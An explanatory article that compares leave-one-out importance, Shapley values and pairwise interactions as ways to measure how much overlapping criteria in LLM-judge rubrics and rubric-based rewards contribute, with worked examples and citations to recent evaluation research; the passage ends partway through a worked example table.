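# Leave-one-out and Shapley importance for overlapping evaluation criteria

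## Rubrics, judges and three ways to measure what a criterion contributes

Leave-one-out importance and the Shapley value are two measures of how much one member of a group contributes to a joint result. Both apply to the written criteria that decide an AI system's grade and, in many training methods, its reward. The two measures agree when each criterion detects faults that no other criterion detects, but they can differ sharply when two criteria detect the same faults. In that case, leave-one-out importance is zero for both criteria, because removing either one alone does not make the grading worse, while the Shapley value divides the credit between them. A third measure, the interaction, measures the overlap.

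### How written criteria become a verdict

A computer can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it can't check a medical explanation or a research summary the same way, because many different answers are acceptable. Developers therefore give the answer to a second language model, the judge, with a prompt that explains how to grade it. The prompt may ask only for an overall mark from 1 to 10, or it may contain a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, with a rule for combining the verdicts into a score. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and sort rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric produces one overall grade, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Their definition also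 requires the criteria to be mutually independent, though in real rubrics they often are not.

A constitution is a document of principles for a model's conduct across all prompts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats it as the general case of a rubric, with the constitution setting which qualities matter before any prompt arrives and the rubric specifying what they mean for one prompt. On this view, constitutional principles, rubric items and instructions in a judge's prompt are all criteria, though they reach the model by different routes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that in the original version of Constitutional AI, the model first learned to critique and revise its own answers using a set of principles. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded answers more likely, and AI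 feedback based on the principles picked the more harmless output. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic explains its reasoning at length instead of listing standalone principles. Claude uses this constitution to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses.

Other projects make the step from text to reward more explicit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a "constitution judge" to reward a model in one stage of training. The constitution has five rules, including honesty, avoiding harm and a preference for six listed cheeses. The cheese rule is there to show how strongly the model follows the document. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored rubric items. It keeps an active set of 89, mostly items that varied enough in the paper's experiments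 to be informative. It then fits their weights to AI-made rankings of answers and uses the weighted sum of their scores as the reward.

### A rubric as a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, show the whole mechanism in a form small enough to follow by hand. They assembled about 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own rubric of 7.5 items on average, which GPT-4o wrote with a reference answer in view. The policy, meaning the model in training, produced 16 answers to each prompt. A judge graded them, and the training algorithm shifted the policy toward the answers with higher rewards. One version of the reward is a weighted sum:

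$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\hat y$ is the answer. The term $c_j$ equals 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The division makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The weight depends on the criterion's importance category and is 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. A Pitfall criterion names a common mistake but is worded positively in the reward, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

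One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis over the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, including two pairs that plainly overlap. In the first pair, an Essential criterion requires the right formula, correctly applied, and an Important one requires the calculation step by step. In the second, another Important criterion requires an explanation of why only a partial correction comes first, and the Pitfall criterion covers failing to mention the risks of overcorrecting.

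Suppose an answer recommends the right dose with the right caution but shows no calculation. It satisfies five criteria but fails both calculation criteria, so it is penalized twice for one omission. The seven weights add up to 5.3 and the two failed criteria account for 1.7 of that, so the reward is 3.6/5.3, or about 0.68.

Under the all-must-pass rule, an answer fails if it fails any criterion, so the bicarbonate answer gets no credit for the five criteria it satisfies. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for yes-or-no checklists, chiefly to grade security reports on simulated cloud systems. The rule can reject many correct answers even when no single criterion looks faulty. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, independently of one another, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct answers pass. When Asgari and colleagues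 relaxed the rule to allow one failed criterion, without changing the verdict on any criterion, the share of correct reports that passed one rubric rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

There are other ways to combine verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, allow negative weights as penalties and then clip the total to between 0 and 1. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality instead of adding points. In the second reward that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge receives the complete rubric and returns a single mark from 1 to 10, with no explicit rule for combining verdicts. This reward gave their strongest results overall.

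The choice of judge matters too, though how much is less clear. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and science rubrics under five different judges and found a substantial spread in scores. Asgari and colleagues usually saw only a few points of difference between judges, but their three judges were all Claude models. It seems safest to treat any figure for a criterion's importance as specific to the judge and rubric used.

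### The value function and a running example

To measure what a criterion contributes, we first have to decide what the rubric is for. For every subset $S$ of the criteria, the value function $v(S)$ measures how well a rubric made of only those criteria serves that purpose. The notation comes from game theory, and game theorists call the criteria players and the subset a coalition.

Suppose the job is to find faults. A judge grades 100 flawed answers under the all-must-pass rule, and $v(S)$ counts the answers that the criteria in $S$ catch. Criteria A and B each catch the same 40 answers. Criterion C catches another 20, and the remaining 40 escape all three. Then:

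- $v(\varnothing)=0$
- $v(A)=v(B)=v(AB)=40$
- $v(C)=20$
- $v(AC)=v(BC)=v(ABC)=60$

Rubric generators can produce completely duplicated criteria. *ARCO* (2026), a study of rubrics for AI agents, shows one rubric with seven byte-for-byte identical criteria and another with seven wordings of a single theme. These examples don't show how common such rubrics are. Developers disagree about whether to remove this overlap. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) treats it as a defect that can distort the total score, and prunes or down-weights correlated criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has models in several roles write criteria independently, then deletes only exact copies. It keeps similar criteria on the ground that agreement between roles can indicate importance.

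### Leave-one-out importance

Leave-one-out importance is the fall in $v$ when one criterion leaves the full set $N$:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

*Data Shapley* (2019) compares the same leave-one-out difference with the Shapley value as a measure of what individual training examples are worth. In the running example, the rubric still catches 60 answers when either A or B alone is removed, but it catches 40 without C. The leave-one-out scores for A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 20, which add up to 20 although the full rubric catches 60.

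Group removal applies the same subtraction to several criteria at once. Removing A and B together lowers $v$ from 60 to 20, a loss of 40, even though each has a leave-one-out value of zero. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives a more extreme example from training data, in which three data points had non-zero leave-one-out values, but none did after the researchers duplicated every point.

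### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, introduced the second measure in 1951 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives a plain definition. Arrange the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and record how much $v$ rises when player $i$ joins those who came before. The Shapley value of $i$ is the expected rise. With three criteria there are six orders:

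| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A adds 40 whenever it arrives before B and nothing when it arrives after, so its average is 20. The three values add up to 60, the whole of what the rubric catches, and they always add up in this way when $v(\varnothing)=0$. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, writes the average as a sum over subsets:

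$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every subset $S$ that contains $i$, and $n$ is the number of criteria. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which the other members of $S$ come first, then $i$, then the remaining criteria. For A the four terms are $\tfrac13\cdot 40$ when A is alone, $\tfrac16\cdot 0$ when it is added to B, $\tfrac16\cdot 40$ when it is added to C and $\tfrac13\cdot 0$ when it is added to both. The total is again 20.

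Credit for catches is easier to calculate under the all-must-pass rule. Asgari and colleagues prove that the credit for each caught answer is then divided equally among the criteria that the answer fails. In the example, A and B share the credit for 40 answers, and C keeps the credit for its 20.

One of Shapley's 1967 examples involves redundancy among traders who own single gloves, where only a complete pair is worth a dollar. With two right gloves and one left, the Shapley value gives each right-glove owner about 17 cents and the left-glove owner about 67 cents. Leave-one-out importance would give the right gloves nothing, because removing either one still leaves a complete pair, and would give the left glove the whole dollar.

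### The interaction

The pairwise interaction compares what two criteria do together with what they do apart:

$$I(A,B)=v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$$

For the running example, the interaction is $40-40-40+0=-40$. A negative interaction indicates overlap, and a positive one indicates that the two criteria together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. When the interaction is zero, each criterion adds as much to the other as it adds to the empty rubric. When $v$ counts catches under the all-must-pass rule, the interaction is minus the number of flawed answers that both criteria catch.

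Most overlap is partial. If we drop C, and A and B each catch 40 answers, 30 of which are the same, then together they catch 50. Removing either one loses the 10 answers that only it catches, so leave-one-out importance is 10 for each. The Shapley value is 25 for each, the average of the 40 answers a criterion adds when it comes first and the 10 it adds when it comes second. The interaction is $50-40-40+0=-30$. With only two criteria, the gap between the Shapley value and leave-one-out importance, here 15, is always half the size of the interaction.

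### When the measures agree exactly

None of this disagreement arises if $v$ is the plain weighted score of one answer with fixed verdicts. Write

$$v(S)=\sum_{j\in S} w_j\,c_j$$

and add criterion $i$ to any subset that lacks it. The score rises by $w_i c_i$, whichever criteria are already there. Leave-one-out importance is this rise measured against the full set, so it equals $w_i c_i$. The Shapley value averages the rise over all orders, and an average of identical numbers is the same number. Every interaction is zero.

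This argument doesn't depend on whether the criteria are correlated. Even if the two calculation criteria in the bicarbonate rubric agreed on every answer, an answer that satisfies both would still gain 1.0 points from one and 0.7 from the other under either measure. Averaging over a thousand answers doesn't change this, because the average points from each criterion still add up to the average score. Correlation does change how much the total score varies between answers, and training responds to that variation.

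Leave-one-out and Shapley importance still agree if the denominator in the *Rubrics as Rewards* formula stays at 5.3 when a criterion is removed, but they can differ if the denominator shrinks with the rubric. For example, suppose the rubric has two criteria of weight 1 and an answer satisfies only the first. The score is ½ with both criteria, 1 with the first alone, 0 with the second alone and, by convention, 0 with neither. Leave-one-out importance is then ½ for the first criterion and −½ for the second, while the Shapley values are ¾ and −¼. Clipping a total at 0 or 1 can also make the two measures differ.

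### Where the dispute begins

The measures can disagree when $v$ is something other than the points themselves, such as a pass/fail verdict. For the bicarbonate answer without a calculation, suppose the all-must-pass rule applies and $v$ is 1 if the rubric fails the answer and 0 if it passes. If one calculation criterion is deleted, the answer still fails the other, so leave-one-out importance is zero for both. The Shapley value is ½ for each, and the interaction is −1. The judge's verdicts are the same ones that produced perfect agreement under the weighted sum.

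A different pass/fail rule can reverse this result. If the rubric tolerates one failed criterion, A and B in the running example catch their 40 answers only when both are present, and C catches nothing on its own. Removing either A or B now loses all 40. Leave-one-out importance is therefore 40 for each, the Shapley value remains 20 for each, and the interaction is +40. Whether two criteria are redundant thus depends on the pass/fail rule and cannot be determined from their wording alone.

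Accuracy is the share of all answers, correct and flawed, that a rubric classifies correctly. The running example includes only flawed answers, which favors strict criteria because adding a criterion under the all-must-pass rule can never reduce the number of catches. One machine-written rubric that Asgari and colleagues tested caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy was 89% when nine-tenths of the test reports were flawed, but 52% when half were. A criterion's importance for accuracy will also change with the share of flawed answers in the test set.

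Criteria can be redundant for ranking answers even when the scores are plain sums. Suppose a good answer satisfies A and B, worth 2 points each, and a poor answer satisfies only C, worth 1. The good answer wins by 4 to 1. It still wins by 2 to 1 if either A or B is removed, but loses if both are. If $v$ is 1 when the good answer wins and 0 otherwise, leave-one-out importance is zero for all three criteria, while A and B each have a Shapley value of ½. This kind of $v$ is relevant to training. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, trained on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, so a criterion affected the training data only if it changed which candidate came first.

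A holistic judge may not give fixed verdicts on individual criteria that can be added up or recombined. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared a language-model judge given a set of principles with a majority vote over the same principles taken separately. The two agreed on which of two answers was better only 73% of the time. Asgari and colleagues found that 41% of faithful answers passed when ten criteria were applied as a checklist, and 75% passed when the judge read the criteria as one paragraph. For a judge that reads the criteria together, computing $v(S)$ requires grading every answer again with only the criteria in $S$ in the prompt.

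The value function that takes the most compute is the behavior of a trained model. Gunjal and colleagues computed a few of its values when they retrained their policy on reduced rubrics and tested it on 1,000 medical prompts. The full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%. Removing all Pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, and removing everything except the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Rubrics without the category labels scored 38.8%, higher than the full rubrics, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence about any group of criteria. Each new value of $v$ requires another training run. Leave-one-out scores for the 89 active items in the reward that Gaebler and colleagues built would take 90 runs, and exact Shapley values, without a shortcut, would take $2^{89}$.

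## The case for leave-one-out: a redundant criterion can be dropped

Leave-one-out importance measures what a rubric loses when one criterion is removed, which is what a developer needs to know to shorten it. For a rubric of $n$ criteria, this takes $n+1$ evaluations. If the loss is zero, the developer can delete that criterion, keep the others, and the rubric will work as well as before. Zero is therefore the right score for a duplicate such as A in the running example, which the developer can drop as long as B stays.

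### Selection and attribution

Statisticians have argued over the same choice for features, the input variables a model uses to predict an outcome. They call the leave-one-out measure LOCO, short for "leave out covariates". *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a feature's marginal importance, what it adds to a model with no other features, from its conditional importance, what it adds once all the other features are known. Leave-one-out estimates conditional importance. A feature can have large marginal importance even if it only repeats information from another feature.

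Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that the right measure depends on the task. Someone choosing features or compressing a model should use conditional measures, which treat shared information as redundancy. Someone explaining which measurements carry a signal may reasonably give importance to several correlated features at once. On this view, a developer deciding what to delete should use leave-one-out, even if Shapley values are useful for explanation. Du and colleagues also examine a method that replaces a feature with a random value consistent with the other features instead of deleting it. Under squared error, this method targets the same quantity as leave-one-out, so a duplicate gets zero importance either way.

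People who write rubrics use an informal version of the test. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls a criterion redundant if removing it would change how points are allocated but not what the rubric evaluates. The guide makes an exception for prerequisites. It counts "code compiles" and "passes tests" as separate criteria, even though code has to compile before it can pass.

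Leave-one-out has no such exception. Code that doesn't compile also fails its tests, so under the all-must-pass rule the compile criterion rejects nothing that the test criterion would accept, and its importance is zero. That is the correct value if the job is to reject faulty code. The compile criterion may still help a programmer find out why the code failed, but measuring that requires a different $v$.

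*Many Voices, One Reward* keeps similar criteria because point allocation can also matter, and because a language model asked to merge them might let its own biases affect what it counts as redundant.

Leave-one-out is a better guide to redundancy than correlation between criteria. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had pairwise correlations between 0.45 and 0.74 over 210 attempts, which suggests two or three underlying qualities. The paper still found all five necessary for deciding whether to accept or reject an attempt. Three contributed by blocking attempts near the acceptance threshold. The other two contributed mainly through their correlation with the rest, which seems a weaker reason to keep them.

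### Leave-one-out in a linear model

*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) makes the most detailed argument for preferring leave-one-out to Shapley values. For a rubric, the features could be the judge's verdicts on each criterion and the outcome an expert's grade. The value $v(S)$ is then the reduction in mean squared error when we predict the grade from the verdicts in $S$.

Suppose the outcome is a linear function of the features plus noise, $Y=\sum_j \beta_j X_j+\epsilon$. Then

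$$\mathrm{LOO}_j=\beta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid X_{-j}])^2\bigr]$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $X_j$. The first factor is the squared coefficient. The second is the part of the variance of $X_j$ that the other features cannot explain. Take a normally distributed feature with variance 1 and a coefficient of 2. If it is independent of the other features, its leave-one-out importance is 4. If it has a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature, that feature explains 81% of its variance, and its importance falls to $4\times 0.19=0.76$. With a perfect copy in the model, it falls to zero.

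Verdinelli and Wasserman compare the two measures in four extreme cases. Each of the $d$ features has variance 1. The feature of interest, $X_1$, has coefficient $\beta$, and each of the others has coefficient $\gamma$.

| Outcome depends on | Features are | Leave-one-out for $X_1$ | Shapley value for $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| $X_1$ only | identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
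| all except $X_1$ | independent | 0 | 0 |
| all except $X_1$ | identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

In the second row, whichever feature comes first in the order explains everything, and the rest add nothing. Each feature comes first in one order out of $d$, so each gets $\beta^2/d$. With ten identical features, a strong signal looks like ten weak ones. In the last row, the same equal division gives a share to $X_1$, although the outcome does not depend on it at all. (Verdinelli and Wasserman print this entry as $\gamma^2d^2$, which leaves out the division.)

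Imperfect correlation produces a milder version of the same effect. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, and only one affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 2. Alone, the real cause explains 4 units of variance and the other feature explains 3.24. Together they explain 4. The Shapley values are 2.38 and 1.62, while the leave-one-out values are 0.76 and 0. Leave-one-out correctly shows that the other feature can be dropped, but it also makes the real cause look fairly minor.

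Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated features. They agree that the Shapley value divides a shared signal, but doubt that dividing it gives people the information they wanted. They also question its axioms, including the one that requires the values to add up to the total, because they see no reason why importance should be additive when features interact. The Shapley value also depends on how a feature performs in every possible submodel, including many poor ones. A rubric developer could likewise ask why a criterion's importance should depend on how it performs in a one-item rubric that nobody would use.

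Their remaining objections are practical. A leave-one-out value of 7.2 means that removing the feature raises prediction error by 7.2, whereas a Shapley value of 7.2 has no such plain meaning. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because accurate estimates can require thousands of refitted models. This second objection is weak for some rubrics, though. When a rubric uses the all-must-pass rule and its verdicts are recorded separately, Asgari and colleagues calculate exact Shapley credit and the leave-one-out loss of catches in a single pass over the table of verdicts.

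### What it takes to remove the effect of correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman think a zero for a duplicated feature can mislead. The zero is correct about prediction, but a user could wrongly conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on the feature. They recommend dividing the raw value by the feature's variance that the other features don't explain, which gives $\beta_j^2$ in a linear model however strong the correlation. For identical features, this becomes zero divided by zero. They think it's better to admit that the data can't determine the importance than to report a small number. If two criteria always receive the same verdict, no amount of grading data can show which one the expert cared about.

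A feature with a large coefficient and a near-perfect copy gets a high normalized score, even though deleting it barely worsens the model's predictions. A developer who wants to shorten a rubric therefore needs the raw value, which measures the effect of deletion. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likens raw leave-one-out values to t-statistics, which divide a coefficient by its standard error. Correlation between features inflates the standard error, so the t-statistic can shrink while the coefficient stays the same.

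Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, had earlier proposed a more general correction. They ask what leave-one-out importance would be if the feature $X$ were independent of the other features $Z$. To answer, they replace the real distribution of the data with

$$p_0(x,y,z)=p(y\mid x,z)\,p(x)\,p(z)$$

The distribution $p_0$ keeps the separate distributions of $X$ and $Z$ and the rule that connects the features to the outcome, but removes the dependence between $X$ and $Z$. Leave-one-out importance is then calculated under $p_0$.

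The correction works only if we can estimate the outcome for combinations of features that seldom or never occur. For two criteria that catch the same faults, we need to know how an expert would grade answers that fail one and satisfy the other. If the criteria are exact duplicates, there are no such answers, and any estimate is extrapolation. In one of the 2023 simulations, the second feature was roughly three times the square of the first, so many combinations of values had no data, and the decorrelated estimate was much too low. The 2021 paper suggests either discarding strongly correlated features before the calculation, which it describes as somewhat ad hoc, or assuming a partly linear model.

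### MinShap and the chain example

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) also argues that a Shapley value cannot show which features to delete. In its main example, three features form a chain in which $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. $X_1$ and each noise term have variance 1. Let $v$ be the variance in the outcome that a set of features explains. For $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ alone, $v$ is 1, 2 and 3, and any larger set has the same $v$ as its last member in the chain.

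| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

$X_2$ has a Shapley value of 5/6 because it is informative in the orders where it comes before $X_3$. But anyone who has $X_3$ can drop the other two criteria without losing any information.

MinShap replaces the average in the Shapley value with the minimum, so a feature's score is the smallest amount it adds to any set of other features. Zheng and Raskutti assume that a feature which adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition they call null monotonicity. They prove that, under this condition, a feature's MinShap score is zero exactly when its leave-one-out importance is zero. If $v$ were known exactly, the two methods would keep the same features.

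MinShap's advantage is in estimation. Zheng and Raskutti ran 100 simulations on each of four models, with 20 features and 3,000 samples, and measured how much the selected features overlapped from one simulation to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.67 to 0.74 for leave-one-out and 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap. Leave-one-out tended to keep features that had no effect. Leave-one-out improved greatly when they repeated it on random halves of the data and kept only the features it selected consistently, but this took much longer.

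MinShap has the same weakness as leave-one-out when criteria are duplicates. In the running example, its scores for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 20. A developer who kept only the criteria with positive scores would keep only C, and the rubric would catch 20 answers instead of 60. Zheng and Raskutti avoid this outcome by assuming that only one smallest set of features performs as well as the full set. Duplicates break this assumption because A with C performs as well as B with C.

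Null monotonicity can also fail for rubrics. Under the rule that tolerates one failed criterion, A catches nothing on its own, so MinShap would score it zero, even though the full rubric catches less without it.

### Removing five criteria from a real judge

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) applied leave-one-out to a rubric for customer-service agents. Its method, RubricForge, shows a language model the cases a judge misgraded, along with the true outcomes, and has the model rewrite the rubric. The finished rubric has five criteria covering authentication, order verification, request fulfillment, tool usage and communication with the user. The judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, reads the whole rubric and returns one pass-or-fail verdict.

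Quinn and colleagues removed each criterion in turn and ran the judge again on 62 test cases. The agent had failed in 52 of them. A false pass is a failed case that the judge accepts. Converted from rates to counts, the results were:

| Criterion removed | Correct verdicts (of 62) | False passes (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 6 |
| Request fulfillment | 47 | 7 |
| Tool usage | 49 | 5 |
| Authentication | 48 | 6 |
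| Order verification | 48 | 6 |
| User communication | 48 | 6 |

They conclude that request fulfillment does most to prevent false passes, that tool usage is mildly redundant, and that the rubric is robust to the removal of any single criterion. The counts are too small to establish any of this. Removing request fulfillment added one false pass, and removing any one of three other criteria did not change the count. Removing tool usage eliminated one false pass, which makes that criterion look slightly harmful. Even the three-case gap between the full rubric, with 6 false passes, and a generic judge, with 9, was not statistically significant ($p=0.248$).

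The unchanged results are weak evidence too. If deleting a criterion would let through an extra 5% of failed cases in the long run, a sample of 52 would still have about a 7% chance of including none of them ($0.95^{52}$). At 2%, the chance would be about 35%. The test could easily miss an effect that would matter to a developer who grades thousands of cases.

The judge was also not very good. It recognized only 2 of the 10 successful cases, and a judge that marked every case as a failure would have scored 52 out of 62. When a rubric contributes so little, deleting one of its criteria can't lose much.

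The paper's case studies give another reason to doubt the zeros. Quinn and colleagues examined the three failures that their rubric caught and the generic judge missed. They attribute one catch to order verification, and another to authentication, order verification and request fulfillment together. Yet the number of false passes stayed at 6 when they removed order verification, and again when they removed authentication. The remaining criteria may have caught the same failures, as would happen if the criteria overlap. Or the judge's explanation may have cited a criterion that had little to do with its verdict. Removing one criterion at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

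### From one harmless removal to several

A leave-one-out value of zero supports dropping a criterion only if all the others stay. In the running example, deleting every criterion with a value of zero at the same time would remove both A and B.

A developer using leave-one-out can avoid this error by deleting one criterion at a time and recalculating the importance of the rest after each deletion. Once A is deleted, the importance of B rises from 0 to 40, so the developer keeps B. The losses at each step add up to the total loss from the deletions. Recalculating requires extra evaluations, and which duplicate remains depends on which one the developer happens to delete first.

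Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a related check for a single feature. They start with the feature alone, add the one most correlated with it, then the next, and calculate the loss from removing the whole group at each stage. If the loss is near zero for the feature alone but jumps when the most correlated feature is removed too, the second feature had been supplying the same information as the first.

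If the group's importance stays near zero as well, the judge may be ignoring those lines of the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested for this on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of criteria while leaving the conversation and the answer unchanged. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge did so in 16.8% of pairs in the set that used Gemma and 32.2% in the set that used LLaMA. A judge that hardly reacts when a criterion is reversed may not react when it is deleted either. That would be a reason to change the judge or reword the criterion rather than drop it, since the criterion might cover a serious fault that nothing else in the rubric mentions.

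Sampling error is hardest to handle when a criterion's importance is near zero, as it is for a redundant criterion. For the squared-error version of leave-one-out, the usual normal approximation breaks down when the true importance is zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no confidence interval that is both reliable in that case and as narrow as it could be, so they widen theirs.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against standard error bars with fewer than a few hundred test items, and finds that bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also perform poorly on such small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gets good results for yes-or-no data with two older alternatives, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals. For the 6 false passes in 52 that Quinn and colleagues observed, a 95% Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 23%. Because they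 tested each version of their rubric on the same cases, a paired comparison would be more precise than comparing such intervals. But where the totals differ by a single case, even a paired comparison would need many more cases to show that a criterion is safe to delete.

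## The case for Shapley values: redundant criteria share the credit

A developer may want to know how much each criterion contributes to a rubric's results, even if no one plans to delete it. Leave-one-out importance measures this poorly. In the running example, it gives A and B no credit for the 40 answers that both catch, while the Shapley value gives them 20 each. Supporters justify this split with a short list of axioms, rules they think any fair measure of contribution should follow.

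### The axioms

The usual list has four axioms, which apply to criteria as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. In the running example, the three criteria must divide exactly 60 catches.
- Symmetry: if two criteria add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them, they get the same value. A and B meet this condition.
- Null player: a criterion that adds nothing to any subset gets zero. An example is a criterion that every answer satisfies.
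- Additivity: if $v$ is the sum of two value functions, a criterion's value is the sum of its values under each. A developer can therefore work out the credit for each answer separately and add up the results.

Sobolev lists three axioms, one of which combines efficiency with the null player rule. Shapley proved that his value is the only measure that satisfies all three.

In the running example, the axioms allow only one way to divide the credit for each of the 40 answers that A and B both catch. C adds nothing to any subset, so it gets zero. A and B are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts. The amounts must add up to the one catch, so A and B get ½ each, or 20 each over all 40 answers.

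Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify as fair, but the argument doesn't need it. Game theorists later proved that efficiency and symmetry are enough to determine the Shapley values if each criterion's credit also depends only on what it adds to each subset.

### Why a duplicate should score above zero

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply the Shapley value to training data and reject leave-one-out because, they say, it fails their conditions for an equitable valuation. Their three conditions match the null player, symmetry and additivity axioms, and leave-one-out satisfies all of them. Removing a null criterion changes nothing, and removing either of two interchangeable criteria has the same effect. If the overall score is the sum of two scores, the loss from removing a criterion is the sum of its losses on each.

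Leave-one-out breaks the efficiency axiom. It satisfies symmetry, which only requires A and B to have equal scores, because it gives both zero. The argument for scores above zero is that the rubric caught those 40 answers and only A and B could have caught them, so their scores should add up to 40.

Leave-one-out scores can also add up to more than the total value. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a task worth 1 that succeeds only if every player takes part. Removing any player loses the whole 1, so with ten players the scores add up to 10. Similarly, in the version of the running example that tolerates one failed criterion, the scores add up to 80 although the rubric catches only 40 answers.

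Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason why importance should add up in this way. They seem right when a developer is deciding whether to delete a criterion, because the developer only needs to know what each deletion would lose. But if a developer wants to report what share of a rubric's catches comes from each criterion, the shares should add up to the whole.

Shapley values also helped Ghorbani and Zou find mislabeled training examples. They trained a different model on each of three datasets that contained some errors, then inspected the examples from lowest value to highest. Ranking by Shapley value took the fewest inspections to find the errors. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression but was no better than random inspection for the other two models. This is probably because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the model, so leave-one-out scores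 are mostly noise. A rubric has far fewer criteria than a training set has examples, so this is only indirect evidence about criteria.

### The formula for all-must-pass rubrics

When one failed criterion is enough to fail an answer, Asgari and colleagues show that the Shapley value has a simple exact formula. For an answer $a$, let $F_a$ be the set of criteria that the answer fails. A rubric made of the criteria in $S$ fails the answer if $S$ contains at least one member of $F_a$:

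$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S\cap F_a\neq\varnothing\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The Shapley value of criterion $j$ for this answer is then

$$\phi_j(v_a)=\begin{cases}1/|F_a| & \text{if } j\in F_a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

We can prove this by adding the criteria to the rubric in a random order. Criteria outside $F_a$ never change the verdict. The verdict changes from pass to fail when the first member of $F_a$ is added, and later members make no difference. Each member is equally likely to be that first one, so each changes the verdict with probability $1/|F_a|$.

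Asgari and colleagues calculate a criterion's catch credit by adding up these shares over flawed answers, which the rubric is right to fail. They calculate its false-fail blame by adding up its shares over correct answers, which the rubric should have passed. They also count its unique catches, which are flawed answers that fail only that criterion.

Their worked example has five answers and four criteria, numbered 1 to 4 here. The cells for each answer show each criterion's share of responsibility for failing that answer.

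| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (flawed) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 (flawed) | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| R3 (flawed) | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| R4 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
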